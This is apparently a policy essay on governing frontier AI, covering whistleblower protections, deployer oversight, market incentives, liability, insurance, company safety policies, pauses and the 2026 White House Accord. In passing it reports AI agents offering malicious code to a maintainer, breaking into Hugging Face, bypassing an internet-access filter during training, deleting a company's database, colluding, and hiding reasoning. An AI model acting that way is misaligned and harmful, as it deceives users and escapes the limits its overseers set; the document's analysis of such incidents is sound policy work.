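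California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that such a breach or danger exists, and may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the whistleblower monthly updates.

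Coxon's case shows how much the act leaves out. Its special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but Coxon worked on making models more capable. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking the law, and he published his warning on social media, which is not one of the act's channels. The act also does not compensate people for shares they give up by resigning. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but mainly when they report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

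The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors in any role when they report AI-related violations, security flaws or serious dangers to the public. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights. Even so, a career is harder to restore than lost pay in an industry with only a few large employers.

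### What engineers do with their concerns

Research on software engineers suggests that recognising a problem is often easier than doing something about it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in their own work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them, because of insecure personal circumstances or their employers' incentives. Because participants chose which concerns to describe, the study describes the obstacles well but cannot be used to estimate how often engineers meet them.

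In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when a launch was near, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising concerns also carried considerable personal risk. Training engineers to notice more problems would therefore achieve little in such a company unless they also had the authority to delay a launch.

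### Professionals and users who check

A deployer usually has less to fear from speaking up than an AI company's employee, but sees much less. A hospital doctor cannot inspect a model's training or know that the same fault has appeared in 50 other hospitals. The doctor can check the model's advice, but the evidence suggests that people do this unreliably even when they are trained and mean well.

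In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but it tested the remedy people usually suggest, which is to train the user.

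Relying on AI may also weaken the skills needed to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the system's mistakes may be making them less able to do so by having them use it.

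Office workers show a similar pattern. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. But distrusting AI does not ensure that people always check its work. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, published a survey of more than 1,100 software developers in January 2026. In it, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

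Ordinary users have even less time and expertise. They also have good reason not to check everything, since someone who verifies every sentence of a summary might as well read the original. Their checks are most useful for mistakes that are obvious and easy to correct, like a wrong delivery address, and least useful for mistakes that look like correct answers.

### The maintainer who refused

An open-source maintainer decides which changes go into software that anyone can use and alter. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, described a case in which an AI agent offered malicious code to a maintainer, who refused it. In early September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) listed agents "trying to trick humans into installing malicious software" among the recent warning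 signs.

The maintainer did what a conscientious person should do, and many of the software's users may never know they were at risk. But successes like this are easier to count than failures, because a maintainer who is fooled does not know there is anything to report.

Society can rely on such vigilance everywhere only if it succeeds almost every time. Suppose an agent offers malicious code to 1,000 maintainers, each of whom refuses it 99% of the time. On average, ten accept it, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If every project adds a second reviewer who independently catches 95% of what the first one misses, the chance that nobody accepts it rises to about 61%. This extra step helps a lot, but two reviewers who use the same AI tool may well miss the same thing.

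The maintainers would also need time. Someone who receives 40 contributions a week and spends an hour on each is already working full time, often without pay, and agents can send 400. Extra reviewers, automatic scans and checks on who is behind a contribution all cost money that a volunteer may not have. The maintainers would also need a quick way to warn other projects and to reach somebody who can stop the agent, because otherwise the agent can move on to the next project.

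### What conscience can do that rules cannot

Nobody could have given the maintainer a rule in advance that described the malicious code. Conscientious people can respond to dangers that no rule covers, which is Cohen's argument for an ethos, applied to safety.

Conscientious employees can also start reform, because they may be the first to see a danger and legislators cannot regulate one they have never heard of. According to 不懂经, some former employees have founded independent auditors so that companies no longer evaluate their own work. The July letter and Coxon's resignation have not yet produced a law, but reforms often take longer than a few months, and politicians would have had less reason to propose any without insiders' warnings.

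### Replacement, ignorance and excessive demands

The most common reply is that someone less scrupulous will replace a careful person who resigns. Suppose a careful tester finds eight of every ten dangerous flaws, and the replacement would find only five. If the tester resigns, three more flaws get through, so resigning is worthwhile only if it persuades the company or a government to do something more valuable than catching them. Coxon's resignation may have met that condition because it became famous, but most resignations do not.

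But the same argument can excuse almost anything. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks and carry on because they believe someone less careful would otherwise get there first. If the staff of five companies each continue because they think their own company is the most careful, at least four of the five groups are wrong, yet all five companies keep racing.

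Employees can weaken the replacement argument by acting together across companies. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees at the two companies then signed a letter urging them to resist the pressure. Companies that refuse together are harder to replace than one that refuses alone, but a joint refusal does not cover companies whose staff do not join.

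Conscientious people may also not know when their help is needed. In the ten-hospital example, a kinder or braver manager would still not have known how many radiologists the other nine hospitals had kept. The researchers who see a model hide its reasoning are in a similar position if they cannot tell whether a rival's model has done the same.

Finally, a system that depends on conscience can place too great a burden on conscientious people. A researcher who already owns valuable shares in another company may be able to bear giving up shares, but an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on the job risks far more. The burden also falls on the wrong people, since those who feel no obligation give up nothing.

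### Conscience inside institutions

These objections count against conscience as a substitute for institutions, but much less against the idea that institutions need it. American aviation has relied on conscience since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so reporting doesn't require giving up a career. Pilots also don't need to know how often the same mistake happens elsewhere, because analysts can compare the reports.

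Under a similar arrangement for AI, a researcher would need only to report that a model had hidden its reasoning, not resign over it. Someone outside the company would compare the report with those from other companies and have the power to order further tests. The researcher would still have to be honest, and might have to disappoint a manager who wanted to release the model. Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't help if an employee chooses not to look closely at the test results and so has nothing to report.

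## Can market competition suffice?

An employee has more reason to examine test results closely if the company profits from finding faults. Markets can sometimes make finding them profitable. Customers may prefer a safer product, good engineers may prefer a careful employer, and an insurer may charge a careless company more. If these incentives were strong enough, companies would compete on safety as they do on price, and society would depend less on unusually brave employees.

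### The race to the top

Dario Amodei had something like this in mind when he helped to found Anthropic, and he calls it the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A careful company publishes its safety techniques, and its rivals adopt them. It also publishes analyses of its risks, which help the public oversee the industry. Because responsible practices attract good staff, other companies have a reason to match them.

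Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei likens this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without anyone directing it. He grants that competition also drives a race to the bottom, but considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it.

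The idea is plausible because few people can build frontier models, and a company that keeps losing them over one practice may find it cheaper to copy the practice than to raise everyone's pay. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and his evidence is personal experience. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, and might drop it once they found out.

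### Which practices have spread?

Company safety frameworks are an obvious place to look for safety measures produced by competition, though political pressure may explain much of their spread. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Some frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one of them 0% on how often the company tests its models. The company wrote only that it typically repeats its evaluations as a model "nears or completes training", without tying them to fixed dates or amounts of computing power.

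According to thezvi, the major developers all test their models before release and now let outsiders test them too, though he doubts that the tests have much power to stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google also publish risk reports that he finds revealing, and even embarrassing for the companies. But he doubts that a rule requiring such reports would achieve much with a company that wanted to get around it.

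The clearest case is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI soon matched the commitment. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, though it also had its own reasons to reassure people, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. thezvi adds that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly because protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive and awkward. Companies do seem to copy each other, but it is easier to copy a public commitment than to do the work it requires.

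### Speeding up while setting an example

thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic's strategy starts two races. To set an example from the front, Anthropic has to build ever more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei acknowledges this tension. A leading company can pull others upward with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which thezvi takes as a reason not to run both races. The bargain looks worse still to someone who considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low, as thezvi does.

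The disagreement depends on how much a leading company speeds up the arrival of dangerously powerful AI and how much its example improves safety research, and nobody knows either quantity. Suppose that such AI would arrive in ten years without the company, and that the company's example makes everyone's safety research 20% more productive. If the company brings the arrival forward to nine years, researchers still get the equivalent of 10.8 years of work done in time. If it brings the arrival forward to seven years, they get only 8.4. In this example, the company does more good than harm as long as it speeds up the arrival by less than about 20 months.

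Good practices can also spread without slowing anyone down. In Gan's model, audits don't change how much each company gains by speeding up. Anthropic seems to face this pressure. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company claims in its prospectus for future shareholders that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. He concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

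### When buyers reward safety

Markets reward safety best when buyers can see how safe a product is, when they would suffer from its faults themselves, and when the seller could pay for what goes wrong. Chatbots that invent facts meet these conditions fairly well, because the companies that deploy them notice the errors and pay for them. For example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. A developer that eliminated such errors would therefore win a lot of business.

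*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the subject, though the company did not fund the research. He argues that competition already encourages developers to prevent frequent accidents that annoy customers, but that preventing a rare catastrophe gives them no clear advantage because customers cannot see the improvement.

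Competition can make safety harder to fund, even when customers value it. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million to develop and makes each customer willing to pay $1 more. A company with 15 million customers would gain $5 million by developing it. If five companies split those customers equally, each would have 3 million and would lose $7 million by developing the test. But in economic models, companies with very similar products may also compete hard on safety to take each other's customers, and can even spend too much on it.

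Reputation also gives companies an incentive to prevent accidents, but they share part of that reputation with the whole industry. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If an accident would cost five equal companies a total of $50 billion in lost business, the company that caused it might lose only $10 billion, and would base its precautions on that smaller loss.

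### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden faults can drive good products off the market. A lemon is American slang for a bad used car. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell for the same price.

The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose two kinds of agent process invoices, and each does work worth $105 a month. The safe kind has a 1% chance each month of making an error that costs the buyer $500, and the unsafe kind has a 9% chance. The expected monthly loss is $5 for the safe agent and $45 for the unsafe one, so a buyer who could tell them apart would pay up to $100 for the first and $60 for the second. The safe agent costs $90 to supply and the unsafe one costs $55.

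If buyers cannot tell safe agents from unsafe ones and half of the agents on sale are safe, they will pay at most the average value, $80. A safe agent costs $90 to make, so the makers of safe agents would lose $10 on each sale, and they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe agents remain and pay no more than $60. Both buyers and makers would have benefited from the sale of a safe agent at $95, but nobody can sell one. The makers of safe agents would have stayed in the market if at least three-quarters of the agents had been safe, because the average value would then have covered their costs.

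A warranty can solve this problem. If each seller promises to pay $500 for every error, the safe agent costs its maker $95 in total and the unsafe one $100. The safe maker can now offer the lower price, and buyers don't need to understand the technology. A trustworthy certificate or a long record of good service could also help.

But neither information nor a warranty for the buyer helps if the errors hurt somebody else. Suppose each error costs a stranger $500. Buyers then value both agents at $105, even if they know exactly how dangerous each one is. The unsafe agent is $35 cheaper to supply, so it will win most customers. The sawmill had this problem, since the furniture makers had no reason to pay extra for an agent that would refuse to collude.

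### Making the developer pay

Liability can add the missing cost to the price. If the law makes the developer pay the stranger $500 for every error, the total costs are again $95 for the safe agent and $100 for the unsafe one. This rule is called strict liability, and under it a developer pays even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, so the victim would also have to show what the developer should have done differently.

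Liability works best when the victim knows who caused the harm. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, could see that Google's search engine had produced an AI summary falsely reporting that the state's attorney general had sued the company. It is seeking more than $110 million from Google. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports Wolf River's claim that the false summary cost it $25 million in sales in 2024.

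If victims can trace only half of the errors in the invoice example, the expected payments fall to $2.50 for the safe agent and $22.50 for the unsafe one. The total costs are then $92.50 and $77.50, so the unsafe agent is cheaper again. The safe agent is cheaper only if victims trace more than seven errors in eight. Courts could raise damages in the cases they see, but they would need some idea of how many they miss. Trout thinks that under present law developers would probably escape liability for many harms from interactions among several agents, because victims could not show who caused them.

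### Damage that nobody can pay for

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $200 million. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $1 billion a year to society and only $100 million to the developer. If the safeguard costs $500 million a year, the developer won't buy it, however strict the liability law is.

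Some developers have become much richer. In mid-2025, Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion bill could bankrupt many AI startups, although Anthropic might be able to raise the money. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That could pay for a very large accident, but only about 13% of a $1 trillion disaster, even if Anthropic owed nothing to anyone else.

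Developers risk losing share value as well as cash, which adds to the deterrent. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Reuters reported that Anthropic might sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and shareholders could lose much of that value in a disaster. But this applies little to smaller developers, and hardly at all to a person with few assets who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

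Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion ready for accidents. Both seem to believe that whoever wins the race will shape humanity's future, which matters far more to them than a legal bill. This is only an intuition, but it suggests that liability will deter companies least when their leaders think the prize is greatest.

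### How insurance could help

Compulsory insurance can make a company take into account the cost of a disaster it could never pay for, because it must pay a premium every year whether or not a disaster happens. If insurers charge less to companies that take precautions, companies have a reason to take them. Trout cites research on environmental damage which found that companies with few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem.

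Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Insurers try to prevent this by making customers bear part of each loss, monitoring their conduct and refusing to pay after serious negligence. Trout considers insurance beneficial only when these efforts prevent more harm than the coverage encourages.

Insurers may also have reason to pay for safety measures that help everyone. A post by LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. The owner ignores that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street takes it into account. American car insurers fund a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. An insurer that covered most frontier developers might likewise pay for a new safety test, because each accident the test prevented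 would save the insurer money.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers first tried to limit their exposure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026.

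Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one excludes physical injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, another excludes only defamation and similar harms, and the third excludes injury or damage from a company's products or finished work.

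*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", an association of insurance agents, quotes an expert who predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who saw more and more insurers apply to use them. But insurers with permission to use the exclusions do not necessarily use them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, AIG and Chubb had the option in October to apply the exclusions in future, and AIG explained that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called AI exclusions a "backward step" and threatened to send clients elsewhere.

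Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI failures that affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $10 million almost every year. If all 10,000 companies use the same model and the claims arise only when that model fails, it will usually pay nothing, but in one year in 100 it will owe $1 billion. The average is the same, but the companies' shared dependence on one model could ruin the insurer. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims arising from one model's failure.

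Other insurers have started to offer cover. Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, 0.25% of the $20 billion accident that Trout considers. Cyber insurers have added AI to their policies, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid access token, so such a policy might not have paid.

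The new policies are most useful for safety when the insurer examines the product first. Some insurers run simulations to estimate how often a system will make mistakes, which amounts to an audit. They can also require safeguards as a condition of cover. But insurers need access to a system to examine it. Ed Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, points out that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview kept it from people insurers rely on to evaluate such models.

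David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested another use of insurance. If staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. This would give executives a strong reason to fix known problems. It could also give them a reason to avoid hearing about problems, which would make it harder to learn from mistakes.

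CSIS, a policy research institute in Washington, argues that for many American businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively forbidden. That may be true of a small deployer whose customers demand proof of insurance, but the richest developers can carry the risk themselves. The head of the AI insurer Testudo said that these developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. They have kept building without it. Trout concludes that insurance could do the most good for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, but that governments would have to require it, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own together.

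### Do customers pay, and does competition shorten tests?

There is little direct evidence on whether customers pay more for safer AI. Anthropic has built a large business with a reputation for safety, but its models are also among the most capable, so its sales don't show whether customers are paying for safety or capability. In its prospectus, the company described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns. During a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety.

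The months after the Hugging Face break-in offer a rough test of whether the market punishes accidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents were responsible, but according to thezvi, Anthropic struggled relative to its rivals that quarter, mainly because of the quality of its models. Customers apparently did not leave OpenAI in large numbers. Too much else changed at the same time for this to prove much, but it is what one would expect when an accident harms a third party.

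The evidence on testing is somewhat better. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that outside evaluators often get three weeks or less with a model before its release. That is enough time to try basic methods and find obvious weaknesses, but usually not to design new tests, build the software a particular test needs or repeat a failed test. Short tests help developers keep to their release dates. Longer tests also take up more of the developer's staff time, and the model may change before its release.

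*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, reports that safety teams at some companies had only hours or days to consider test results before some past releases. Trout cites press reports of companies that rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers thought that safety research deserved more priority.

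This evidence shows that developers hurry, but not that competition is the reason. A company without rivals would also have release dates and impatient investors. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to compare how long the same company tests when a rival is about to launch and when none is. Still, rivalry is probably part of the explanation, since companies themselves have acknowledged the danger of a race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company wrote that it feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

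### What markets supply and what they presuppose

Markets contribute to each of the six background conditions, but each contribution depends on something that buyers and sellers do not provide by themselves.

| Condition | What markets can supply | What they presuppose |
|---|---|---|
| Common minimum safeguards | Protection against faults that customers notice and pay for | Rules for dangers to outsiders, and for companies that cut corners |
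| Shared knowledge of tests and incidents | Published techniques that rivals copy, and insurers' records of claims | A duty to report failures that companies would rather hide |
| Traceability | Identity checks and activity logs, where customers want them | Common standards, and a right for victims to see the records |
| Hardened targets | Security products for those who can afford them | Pressure on suppliers whose weak security mainly harms others |
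| Liability and compensation | Insurance for losses of moderate size | Courts, liability law and somebody to pay for the largest disasters |
| Authority and means to halt a system | Tools for switching off one's own agents | Legal power to stop somebody else's |

Markets are best at providing hardened targets, because a company that buys better security protects itself first. They are worst at providing the authority to halt a system, because the owner of a profitable but dangerous agent has little reason to sell anyone the right to switch it off. Insurance falls in between, because an insurer can reward a furniture maker for checking its agent's messages only if the sawmill could otherwise discover the deal and sue successfully.

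## Can AI companies govern themselves?

Self-governance means that companies set rules for themselves without legal compulsion. These rules can include precautions that neither their customers nor their insurers demand. A single company can bind itself, as several frontier developers have done in their safety policies. It can do this immediately, but its rules don't apply to its rivals. An industry body can bind the rivals that join, but its members first have to agree on the rules and on what happens to anyone who breaks them.

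### How a company's safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It typically sets a capability threshold, the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, and the consequence if those safeguards are not ready.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reached the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. It reached the Critical level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards before it released a High model. For a Critical model, it also promised safeguards during development and said it would halt further development until it had specified them.

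A company can think more clearly about what would make it stop if it decides in advance rather than the week before a launch. But it still judges itself. Its testers may miss an ability that someone with better tools or more time would find, and its managers decide which safeguards are sufficient and can change the policy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival.

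The company also employs the people who apply the thresholds. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had crossed the thresholds. The report appeared in August, about a week after OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI. Other OpenAI staff may have taken over the team's work, but no outsider could have prevented the change.

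### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

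Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones are less able to do useful safety research. Gan's model gives this some support, because when one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less. A promise that a company would break under pressure also protects nobody, and it may mislead a government that relies on it.

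However, a pledge to pause would matter most in a close race. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one could be required to pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead over all the others. If two companies were level, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models were.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a commitment to publish a roadmap for its safety work and reports on its models' risks. These help outsiders check what the company is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

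In August, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the autumn it delayed its next model by six weeks. So the company was still willing to pause after it stopped promising to do so, but these measures were short, and Anthropic chose when they began and ended.

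### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's record in 2026 is the best evidence that a company will sometimes pause development while racing competitors. After its 7 August announcement about Critical cyber capabilities, it paused whatever internal work on GPT-6 Astra did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

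On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). About a week later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

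These decisions cost money, and some delayed products. But several followed embarrassing incidents, and pausing after an incident may also protect a company's reputation. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but nobody outside the company had to agree.

OpenAI itself thinks the arrangement is unsatisfactory. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers have comparable standards. It proposes common capability thresholds, which a developer could pass only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

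OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Lower is better, since a model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4.

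Companies could agree on perplexity, a single number that measures how well a model predicts text, more easily than on a long list of dangerous abilities, and OpenAI has begun publishing its own results. But their scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and divided it into words the same way. Perplexity is also an indirect measure of danger, since two models may predict text equally well even though only one was further trained to break into computers.

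### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments they had made to the US government, beginning in 2023. It used a detailed scoring scheme to grade what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

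A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and said nothing because details of its defences would help thieves. But customers and governments cannot rely on protection that nobody outside the company can confirm, and outside inspectors could have checked the defences confidentially.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so companies could not close the gap just by copying one another. The study assessed only the written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

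The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers conduct as well as policies. For the Winter 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its preparations to control very powerful systems. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose the indicators, so a critic could reasonably object to the weight given to those preparations. The grades also predate the pauses of 2026.

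### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies accepted common duties in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main clauses. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
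- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and seeing that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the four duties into law might later make sense.

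One advantage of the accord over separate company policies is that it commits fierce rivals to the same basic structure. In July, xAI was still the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing the accord.

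The duties are also loose. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a single testing method, so each company can pick its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks also chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and many securities with the highest rating later lost most of their value. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if accreditation were required, but the concern is sound.

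A company that breaks the accord also faces no specific consequence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

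A public promise can still have legal effects. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case against a developer that advertised controls it did not have. The FTC has opened investigations into several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. However, the legal risk also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

In early December, most of the accord was still a plan. Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. So more than two months after the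 signing, audits could not yet show whether the controls worked.

### A standards body without the government

The three leading developers have a more ambitious plan to bind their industry. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, any frontier model, open or closed, would have to pass them before entering the US market, wherever it came from.

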